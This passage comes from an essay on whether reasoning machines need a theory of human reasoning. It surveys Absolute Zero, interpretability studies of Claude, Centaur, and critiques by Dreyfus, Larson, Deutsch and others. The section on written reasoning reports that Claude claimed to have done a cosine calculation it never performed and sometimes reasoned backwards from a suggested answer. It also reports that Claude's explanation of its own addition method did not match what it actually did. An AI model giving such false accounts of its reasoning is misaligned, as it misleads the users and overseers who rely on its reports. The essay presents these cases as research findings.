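R1-Zero still relied on people to write its problems and supply the correct answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed this source of help as well. Their model set its own problems, all of which were about short computer programs. Each problem involved a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model had to work out one of the three from the others:

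- In deduction, it worked out the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it looked for an input that would make the program produce the given output.
- In induction, it wrote a program that fitted examples of inputs and outputs.

The computer ran the programs to check that the problems were valid and the answers were right. The model got a reward of 1 for a right answer. It also got a reward for setting a problem that it solved in some attempts but not all. This reward was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, so the model got 0.75 for a problem it solved in two of eight attempts. It therefore learned to set problems that were difficult but possible.

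This training improved the model at mathematics, although it had practised only on programs. Average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 percentage points for a general base model and by 15.2 for one specialised in code. Across programming and mathematics, the better version scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable models, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The model also developed different methods for different problems. It used trial and error when looking for an input, and often wrote a plan in a program's comments before writing the code.

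The name *Absolute Zero* recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, but this model started from what it had learned from human text. Larger base models gained more from the training: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

A language model with random weights would probably learn nothing from this method, because a random string of tokens is almost never a working program or a correct answer. Every attempt would fail, so every advantage would be zero. In Go, by contrast, a random move is still legal and one of the two players always wins, so even the first games contain something to learn from.

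The researchers also chose three types of problem: deduction, abduction and induction, categories philosophers have long used to classify inferences. So the design included a little theory of reasoning. But these categories describe what a reasoner is given and what it has to work out, and don't specify how a person or a machine does it.

Zhang and colleagues trained their small models without any human text. Somebody still had to write the program that generated the training problems and solutions, and that program contained the correct steps for every problem. R1-Zero's builders did not need to write such a program, because human text already contained examples of reasoning on almost every subject.

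### Human text and human theory

The objection about what the base model had read is right that these models depend on human thought, much of which is carried by language. Lupyan and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could invent number words alone, yet children learn them easily, and that people without such words struggle to keep track of exact quantities. A model that learns to predict text picks up thousands of similar concepts that earlier generations worked out. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that the intelligence of language models, like our own, depends on the work of countless human minds.

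Rothschild goes further and argues that only systems trained extensively on natural language can reason across a wide range of subjects. He says this is because language leaves out most of the irrelevant detail. The whole of *War and Peace* takes up about three megabytes, roughly the same as half a minute of poor-quality video. Predicting what happens next is much easier in a description of a scene than in a recording. If he is right, a record of what people have said and written may be necessary for building general reasoning machines, at least with present methods.

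But a record of human thought is different from a theory of it. A collection of proofs, arguments and forum discussions contains many steps of reasoning, and engineers can train a model on them without knowing what the steps have in common, or even reading them. Brewers likewise depended on yeast for centuries, starting each batch of beer with some from the last, without knowing that it was alive.

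A defender of the claim could reply that large models may reason well because their training data taught them what people had discovered about reasoning. That data includes logic textbooks, guides to solving mathematical problems and, very probably, some of Newell and Simon's own papers. To test this explanation properly, someone would have to train a large model on text with all such works removed and see whether it reasoned any worse.

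The experiments with Llama suggest that examples matter more than descriptions. The Countdown solutions that helped it showed checking and backtracking without explaining why these are good habits, and they helped even when the answers were wrong. In any case, accepting the reply means giving up the original claim, because if a model can learn a theory of reasoning from the text it is trained on and use it, its builders do not have to understand that theory.

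## Do trained models reason the way people do?

Nobody specified how language models should reason, so experiments are needed to find out whether they reason as people do. If they reason differently, a machine can reason without emulating people. If they reason the same way, they may have learned human methods from text, including some that nobody had described. Neither result alone shows that builders needed a theory of human reasoning, because engineers built the models before anyone studied how they reason. But a trained model that reasoned by the same steps as people would refute the likeness version of the claim, which says that builders need such a theory if they want a machine that reasons as people do.

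### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds two-digit numbers without writing down any steps. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that the model follows two paths at the same time, rather than recalling a memorised sum or adding the last digits and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. For 36 + 59, one path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits and finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

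The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suggested that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but develops its own method of calculating them through training on the answers themselves.

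A researcher who relied on the model's account, as Newell and Simon relied on transcripts, would have written a program that carries digits. Ericsson and Simon had warned against asking people to explain their reasoning afterwards, and that warning also applies to the model's account.

Parts of the model's method resemble human arithmetic. Many people also know the one-digit sums by heart, and anyone checking a restaurant bill may estimate the total. In 1999 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found that exact and approximate arithmetic rely on partly different areas of the human brain. But people who add 36 and 59 in their heads don't normally get the tens from an estimate and the units from a separate calculation, so the model seems to combine familiar methods in an unfamiliar way.

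The researchers could not simply read this method off the network, because most of its units respond to several unrelated things. They worked as follows:

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's units with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.
2. They ran a problem through this network and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer. The result was a diagram of the computation.
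3. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.
4. They returned to the original model, suppressed or replaced a group of features, and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described these tools in a companion paper. The last step gives the best evidence because it tests the model itself rather than the substitute.

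One test used a citation to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 would have come out in 1960, so the article dated from 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted that year, although the text contained no request for a sum. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

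These methods reveal only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even those examples leave out most of the computation. The diagrams also don't explain how the model moves information from one word to another. According to Anthropic, understanding the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, whereas a modern model may write thousands of words to solve one problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) still described the method as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. The addition study is therefore good evidence of how one model did one kind of sum, but it can't show how much of a model's reasoning is humanlike.

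### Steps inside the network

The same researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have memorised the answer, but they found that features for Texas became active as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gave four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to use the information, this use must support reliable behaviour, and the state must help cause that behaviour. The Texas features meet these conditions well, at least in this example, which counts against the view that language models only look up memorised text. Lindsey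 and colleagues also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both reasoning and remembering.

Trained models sometimes fail to combine two facts they have learned separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined such failures in unfamiliar cases and attributed them to a mismatch between the layers in which a model represents the linking fact and the layers in which it reasons with that fact. A person can usually avoid this problem by keeping the linking fact in mind until they have used it.

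Some of the other examples look more human. When asked to continue a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, then wrote the line to end in "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word. Working backward from a chosen end is one of the heuristics in the Logic Theorist, but nobody had programmed it into Claude. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

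The researchers also gave the model the kind of task that MYCIN's builders had spent years on. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain under her right ribs, and the task was to choose one more symptom to ask about. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the features for it became active, along with weaker ones for gallbladder disease. The model's answer was disturbed vision, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

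A doctor might well reason like this, but the researchers pointed out that the case was a textbook one. In a harder case, the model seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some medically sounder than others.

A study that Anthropic released in July 2026 went further and looked for a place in the network where such intermediate steps appear together. It started from the global workspace theory of the human mind, which holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain at once. According to the theory, we can report and reason with only the small amount of information that becomes available to all of them.

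Anthropic's researchers searched Claude for internal states that it could put into words. They found a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts it was working with, and called this J-space after the Jacobian, the mathematical tool they used to find it. Anthropic reported that when the model worked on a multi-step mathematics problem, the intermediate results appeared in J-space in the right order. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) described a "surprisingly human-like division" between this deliberate reasoning and the far larger amount of automatic computation beneath it.

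Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, agreed that J-space closely resembles the human workspace in several ways. Their opinion carries weight because they developed the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory.

The study is the best evidence so far that trained models and people organise reasoning in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence that they take the same steps. A workspace holds intermediate results no matter what method produced them, and any system that solves problems in stages has to keep such results somewhere. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* starts from this point. For example, a model that can work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything needs some internal state that represents 7.

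### Do the written steps show how a model reasons?

Current models do most of their difficult reasoning in writing. This written reasoning looks like the transcripts that Newell and Simon collected from people thinking aloud, and researchers can get an unlimited amount of it. But it is useful as data only if it shows how the model reached its answer.

Trained models sometimes don't reason the way people do. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of this inside the network. When they suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there.

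Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how each written step of a model's reasoning changed the probability of its final answer. The probability usually jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the model stopped writing, and then remained stable. Stopping the model at that point shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

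*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three models proposed only one distinct answer in 84% to 89% of their attempts, but on average proposed it five to nine times before stopping. The researchers thought that an internal confidence signal might explain when a model stops. They found a pattern of activity that corresponded to the model's stated confidence, and strengthening or weakening it changed how often the model went back over its work. People who feel unsure also tend to check again, but few would repeat the same answer that many times.

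So some of a model's written reasoning is padding, although *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that how much the written steps matter depends on how hard the task is.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared models and people on seven kinds of problem, from simple arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. The models wrote more on problems that took people longer. This was true both among problems of the same kind and between different kinds.

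The result is striking because nobody had trained the models to match human response times. But a problem that needs more steps takes longer by almost any method. Wang's program, for example, also produced longer proofs for harder theorems. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warned in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that the length of a model's reasoning does not show which mechanism produced it.

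In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues compared the content of reasoning steps in 54 think-aloud transcripts from people and well over 100,000 written solutions by models. They looked in both for 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as monitoring one's own progress. People used more abstraction, while the models tended more to list surface details. On loosely defined problems, the models tended to work through a fixed sequence when a more flexible approach would have worked better.

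Fifty-four transcripts are not many, but Newell and Simon used the same kind of evidence, and it points to a real difference. The study also gives some support to their advice to learn from people, since the models did better on complex problems when the researchers guided them on how to structure their reasoning.

### Do models give the answers people give?

Errors can reveal more about a method than right answers do. Most people who hear that all flowers need water and that roses need water will accept that roses must be flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same argument would show that cats are flowers. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models make this mistake too, and that believable conclusions mislead them in much the same way.

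Other human errors mostly disappeared as the models improved. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5 cents. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that some earlier models often gave the tempting answer to such questions, while ChatGPT mostly got them right. A model can learn a human error from text in which people make it, so a shared error doesn't prove that the model reasons as people do.

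*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has Tenenbaum as one of its two senior authors, is one of the largest comparisons so far. The researchers converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models. The experiments were about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident, what someone wants, or how objects will move. Many of the questions have no right answer, so the researchers measured how closely the models' average answers followed people's.

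They used R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages, which is 1 for a perfect match. To find out how high a score they could reasonably expect, they split the human participants in half and compared the two halves.

| Material | Best model compared with people | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

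Larger models matched people better, but over two years the match improved much more slowly than scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Physical reasoning was among the weakest areas.

The gap does not seem to come from poor data. When the researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is also little sign that the models differ from people by being cleverer. In the eleven experiments where the original papers reported accuracy, people scored 79% and Gemini 73%, which could be due to chance, and Gemini resembled people more in the experiments where it did better relative to them.

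Wu and colleagues suggested that training suits subjects in which a program can check the answer. If so, rewards for correct answers improve a model's mathematics without making its judgements about blame any more like a person's. But the study compares only the answers, not how long people took or what steps they followed, so a model could match people on all 258 experiments and still reason differently.

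### Centaur

The models in that comparison had no special training in predicting human behaviour. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur to do this, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

Researchers wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. The experiments covered memory, learning, gambling and other kinds of decision. The researchers then added a small number of new weights to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained only these to predict each participant's next choice.

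Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than the specialised models that psychologists had written for the task. The researchers also tested it on experiments that differed from those in its training data, including a new version of the two-step task, in which participants look for treasure. In the familiar version, they choose one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. They then choose one of two aliens on that planet, and each alien's chance of giving them treasure changes slowly.

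The task separates two ways of learning, and most people use some of each. Suppose someone takes the first rocket, lands on the planet it reaches less often and finds treasure. A person who repeats rewarded choices will take the first rocket again, while one who considers where each rocket usually goes will switch to the second, because it is more likely to reach that planet.

The new version replaced the rockets with magic carpets. The researchers scored each model by its loss, here the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. The psychologists' model scored 0.61, or about 54%, and Llama 0.63, or about 53%. Giving each option a 50% chance would score 0.69. Centaur also did better than Llama on a task with three options where the training version had two,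 and on logical reasoning problems, which its training data did not include.

These results show that Centaur predicts people's choices well. Its creators made the larger claim that it captures human cognition, and presented it as a step towards the kind of unified theory Newell had called for. Critics have mostly attacked the claim about cognition.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur understands the tasks at all. They removed the instructions from four of them. In a second version, they also removed the descriptions of what happened, leaving little more than a record of the choices. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer with the letter J. A participant who understood that order would have answered J every time instead of choosing as the original participants did. But Centaur often still predicted the original choices better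 than the psychologists' models did, even though those models had the relevant information about the task.

Some people keep choosing the same option and others alternate, and a system can learn such habits from past choices and use them to predict the next one without knowing what the options mean. Liu and Ding did find that Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. Relying on past choices is also legitimate for a model built to predict people rather than to follow instructions, but it doesn't support the claim that Centaur reasons through the task as people do.

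The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of human ability. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, whereas Centaur could repeat 256. Newell and Simon had attributed people's selective search to their small short-term memory. A model without that limit may correctly predict the behaviour that results from the limit, but it cannot explain that behaviour.

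### LAPITHS

In 1958, Newell and colleagues had to answer the objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. Researchers who continue their work on theories of the mind now raise the same objection against language models. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine has humanlike mechanisms because it performs like a human.

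Their paper tests Centaur in three ways, all of them on the two-step task. The first compares its design with what psychologists believe people do. Da Pelo and colleagues listed four requirements:

- learning a little from each result as it comes in
- planning by combining the chances of reaching each planet with the value of what is there
- remembering the first choice until the outcome is known
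- having a memory that holds only a few items

They concluded that Centaur meets only the third. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching human behaviour, but only 0.17 for structure. Its overall score, which also includes the range of tasks it can do, was 0.42. When they changed the weights of the parts by 30%, the overall score stayed between 0.32 and 0.51.

The low score for structure depends on debatable judgements. Da Pelo and colleagues concluded that Centaur does not learn during the task because its weights stay fixed, but a language model can adapt to earlier results that are still in its input. They also concluded that it does not plan, because nobody had built in an explicit planning mechanism. But models can learn steps that nobody built in, such as the step from Dallas to Texas that researchers found. The score therefore measures how far Centaur's design departs from a theory of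 human thinking, and does not settle what the model learned to do.

For the second test, Da Pelo and colleagues gave the task to five general-purpose language models without training them on human choices. The best scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. At first sight, Centaur's special training seems to have added little.

But the researchers had given these models a file listing which choices would produce treasure on the current turn, which human participants could not have known. When they withheld it from two of the models, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as chance. The test therefore doesn't show that ordinary models can predict people as well as Centaur. It does illustrate the ascription fallacy, since a system that could look up the winning choice scored almost the same as one that had learned from millions of human decisions.

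The third test was about the brain. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the task better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues asked language models to write down how active each of 14 brain regions would be. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with real scans. But the instructions included a typical pattern of activity, and a model could score well just by repeating it. For that reason, the researchers did not compare this figure with Centaur's, which came from a different kind of analysis. Their result does show how easily a model can achieve a high correlation with brain scans for a trivial reason.

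The general objection is sound, and it is stronger now than in 1958 because many systems with different designs produce similar answers. Shah and colleagues recommended two remedies. The first is to concentrate on the cases an experiment was designed around, because a model could have a good average score and still get those cases wrong. In the two-step task, these are the choices people make after finding treasure on a rocket's less usual planet. The second is to compare versions of a model that differ in only one respect, to see which part of the design produces the humanlike behaviour.

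### Have the models helped to explain the mind?

Trained models have helped a little to explain human reasoning, in particular areas. In the clearest example, Binz and colleagues, the team behind Centaur, used DeepSeek-R1 to describe the strategy behind people's choices in an earlier experiment. Participants had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. According to the model's description, people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie.

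That rule predicted people's choices less well than Centaur did, so the researchers examined the choices that Centaur got right and the rule got wrong. In many of them, people had followed the best expert against the majority. The researchers revised the rule to give some weight to both the best expert and the majority, and it then predicted people about as well as Centaur. The revised rule is a short theory of one task that anybody can read and test. Centaur was useful because it showed how much of people's behaviour the first rule had left unexplained.

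Language models have also helped psychologists who study reading. People slow down at words they did not expect, and the measure of surprise that EM-LLM uses helps predict where they will slow down. But Shah and colleagues noted that larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better. A model trained on far more text than any person has read will predict some words better than a human reader does, so improving its predictions of text can make it a worse model of the reader.

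Interpretability researchers have so far borrowed more from the science of the mind than they have contributed to it. Anthropic's team took the idea of a workspace from a theory of the human brain and used it to find a similar arrangement in a model. This suggests that the arrangement may be useful to more than one kind of reasoner, but only research on people can show whether the theory is right about them.

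## Are there kinds of reasoning that cannot be built without a theory of them?

Nobody specified how Claude should add two numbers or plan a rhyme. A defender of the prerequisite claim can accept this and still hold that some other kind of reasoning cannot be built without a theory of it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus proposed everyday judgement, the computer scientist Erik Larson the guessing of explanations, and the physicist David Deutsch creativity. Others have argued that human intelligence as a whole cannot be reproduced, either by any computer or by any machine that learns from data.

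### Dreyfus and everyday judgement

RAND, where Newell and Shaw had worked on the Logic Theorist, also published one of the first detailed attacks on their approach. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI researchers to alchemists, who were so successful at distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. His argument runs like this:

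1. A digital computer can work only with separate, unambiguous pieces of information and explicit operations on them.
2. In everyday situations, nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter, or fix the meaning of each one.
3. People cope with such situations because they do not think by applying explicit operations to separate facts.
4. So digital computers cannot match people in everyday situations, and attempts to simulate human thinking will stall.

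One of his examples was betting on horses. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, its jockey and its past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

He found a similar difficulty in language. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words, whose meanings depend partly on the first. He thought that a program needing exact meanings could not determine the meaning of any word without first determining the meanings of all the others.

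Dreyfus used Newell and Simon's own transcripts in his account of how people think. One chess player had started by saying he noticed that an opposing rook was undefended. Newell and colleagues estimated that players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so this player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought the player was dimly aware of the whole board, as people are aware of a ticking clock and notice it only when it stops. If the player had been searching unconsciously, Dreyfus argued, it was odd that he stopped at the rook and continued slowly and consciously from there. Simon later attributed such noticing to the thousands of patterns a master has stored, an explanation that also doesn't involve search.

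Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and made a forecast for each:

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, finding a way through a maze by trial and error | Good |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, logic with a mechanical test for validity | Good |
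| Complex formal | Chess, Go, mathematics with no such test | Slight |

Hubert Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and expert systems later failed as he had described, when a fact that nobody had listed turned out to matter. But his forecasts for non-formal and complex formal activities were wrong. He lost a game of chess to the program Mac Hack Six in 1967, and digital computers now translate, recognise faces and beat the best human players at Go.

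He wrongly assumed that a computer working with exact numbers must also reason in an exact and explicit way. A neural network's weights are exact numbers, and the computer multiplies and adds them by fixed rules, but none of those rules is about horses or the meanings of words. A transformer also avoids the circle he found in language, because it repeatedly adjusts its representation of every word in light of the others and never has to settle one first.

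Dreyfus had partly allowed for this possibility. He accepted that the brain obeys physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it, but thought simulating it was hopeless in practice because nobody knew the equations. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had wondered about a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus thought such a computer would have to be an entirely different kind of machine, but an ordinary digital computer can run a neural network that fits Shannon's description fairly well.

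Dreyfus's argument is an odd one to use in support of the view that human reasoning must be understood first. If everyday judgement doesn't consist of rules, the theory that Newell and Simon were looking for does not exist, and anyone who succeeds in building a machine that reasons must do so without it. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took neural networks more seriously than they had taken heuristic programs. They still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs, desires and emotions and a similar body. Their claim is about how closely a machine's reasoning would resemble a person's, and the poor match between language models and people on everyday physical reasoning gives it some support.

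### Larson and the guessing of explanations

Larson (2021), in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, based his argument on a distinction between three kinds of inference, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Someone who knows that all the beans in the bag are white, and that these beans came from the bag, can deduce that these beans are white. Someone who takes several handfuls from the bag and finds only white beans can infer by induction that all the beans in it are white. Someone who finds white beans on the table next to a bag of white beans may guess that they came from the bag. Peirce called this third kind abduction. It goes from an observation to a possible explanation, and it may be wrong, since the beans could have come from somewhere else.

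Larson's argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence requires abduction, because people use it constantly, even to follow a conversation.
2. Abduction is neither deduction nor induction, nor any combination of them.
3. Programmers know how to automate only deduction, as in theorem provers, and induction, as in machine learning.
4. So nobody can build a general intelligence until somebody works out how to program abduction.

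The first two steps are plausible. Programs such as MYCIN did choose the best explanation of a patient's symptoms, but only from a list that people had written. Larson was more interested in how people come up with an explanation that is not on any list, and he was right that nobody had a theory of this.

The weak step is the claim about what programmers can automate. Machine learning is inductive in that engineers use many examples to adjust a network, but that doesn't mean the trained network can perform only induction. Natural selection only keeps what has worked before, yet it produced people, who are very good at abduction. When Claude inferred pre-eclampsia from a pregnant woman's symptoms and asked about her vision, it guessed at an explanation and then tried to test it, although pre-eclampsia is a standard textbook diagnosis.

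Larson also pointed to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to require common sense. One question asks what "it" refers to in a sentence saying that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Larson treated computers' poor results as a sign that they lacked abduction. But Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and three colleagues, some of whom had helped to develop the challenge, later wrote in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that language models had scored above 90% by 2019, and that this had not solved the problem of common sense. They may be right, but then the test can't support Larson's argument either.

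### Deutsch and creativity

Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, made the most direct case for the prerequisite claim. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he wrote that research on general AI had made no progress because nobody understood how creativity works, and that once somebody did, programming it would not be difficult. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A general intelligence must be able to create new explanations.
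2. New explanations come from guessing and then criticising the guesses. Nobody can derive them from data.
3. Nobody can program a process without being able to explain it.
4. Nobody can yet explain how people come up with good guesses.
5. So nobody can yet program a general intelligence.

This view of knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch inferred from it that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. If so, a theory of human creativity would be a theory of creativity in general, and Deutsch would not need a separate argument for studying people.

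In the essay, Deutsch also argued against training. He wrote that programmers had improved chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 by confining them ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence would choose and revise its own objectives, so it could lose interest in winning, play for an amusing position or invent another game. He concluded that programmers would have to give up setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, and that a stream of rewards and punishments from outside would be "poison" to creative thought.

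He was describing almost exactly the reinforcement learning that has since produced the best reasoning models. But a trained system can do more than its training objective specifies. A base model trained only to predict text can write a story or look for a mistake in a proof. Simon had made a similar point in 1983, that the person who writes a learning program need not know what it will learn.

Deutsch's account of evolution conflicts with the premise that nobody can program what they cannot explain. He called the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought starting in the universe, and it started without an explanation of creativity. He also considered whether people could make artificial thinkers evolve from apelike programs in a virtual world. He objected that this would probably cause enormous suffering, which would make it the most immoral experiment in history, but he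 did not call it impossible. The suffering is a serious reason not to run the experiment, but if it could work, a theory of creativity is not strictly necessary.

Deutsch made a better point when he noted that Bayesian updating can only choose among or adjust existing guesses, so new ones have to come from somewhere else. Tenenbaum's group ran into the same limit and got round it by having a language model propose the factors for its probabilistic programs. The new guesses therefore came from a trained network, and nobody has explained in detail how it produces them.

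### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Jobst Landgrebe, an entrepreneur with a background in medicine and mathematics, and the philosopher Barry Smith made a broader argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022):

1. To give a machine general human intelligence, engineers would have to emulate the human cognitive system or something equally capable.
2. A computer can emulate a system only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
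3. The human cognitive system is a complex system, and nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer can have general human intelligence.

Complex systems in their sense include the weather and living things. Such a system has parts that affect one another in ways that change over time. It exchanges energy with its surroundings and never settles into a pattern that would let a sample of its past reliably predict its future. Physicists can model a planet's orbit very accurately because few things affect it, but forecasters, who know the physics of air well, still cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon three weeks ahead.

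In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport argued that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that a perfect model is impossible in practice with present mathematics, not that it is logically impossible or that nobody will ever find a different kind of theory. He also thought that a perfect model might be unnecessary and could even be a hindrance.

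The point about perfection is his strongest. A weather model that cannot predict a particular storm can still produce realistic storms. Similarly, nobody will predict exactly what a certain person will say next Tuesday, but an intelligent machine only has to say something sensible. Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with complex systems is a good reason to doubt that anyone can copy an individual mind, which bears on Chalmers's emulation argument. But it doesn't show that every system as capable as a mind must contain an accurate model of one.

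Their argument also had a testable consequence. In *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith proposed convincing conversation as a necessary condition for general intelligence, and argued that neither hand-made models nor machine learning could master it in full generality. Six years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time and then decide which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is well short of full generality, so the experiment does not refute Landgrebe and Smith. But the model succeeded far more often than one would expect if samples of past conversation were no guide to future ones. Landgrebe and Smith kept their thesis in a second edition of the book in 2025.

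In a forum contribution, Veres argued that we learn nothing about human competence from a machine's success at a task, and that the success therefore gives no reason to expect general intelligence. The first claim is close to the objection that Newell and colleagues faced in 1958. It is mostly right, since we learn little about how people multiply from a calculator. The conclusion follows only if general intelligence has to be human competence. Otherwise, success at one task is weak evidence of general intelligence, and success at many unrelated tasks is stronger evidence, whatever we learn about people from it.

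### A theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues offered a mathematical proof. They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to produce humanlike behaviour by machine learning under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method and collect error-free examples of human behaviour.

They defined her problem precisely. A situation s is a description n bits long of whatever a person might respond to. B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that would be appropriate in situation s. D is the probability distribution from which the examples come, each consisting of a situation and an appropriate behaviour. From these examples, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

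Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program behaves appropriately in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random behaviour would be appropriate. The last term is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if one behaviour in a hundred is appropriate, random behaviour succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time could meet the target. Van Rooij and colleagues set the target this low on purpose, because if meeting it is intractable, matching people must be at least as hard.

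Their theorem is that no method can always find such a program in a reasonable time, where "reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They proved it by connecting Dr Ingenia's task with another problem:

1. Take a distribution about which one of two things is true. Either some program no longer than K always behaves appropriately, or no program that short does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to decide which.
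2. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, including many that people have tried and failed to solve quickly for decades.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Run it on examples from the distribution, then test the resulting program on new examples.
4. If the program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
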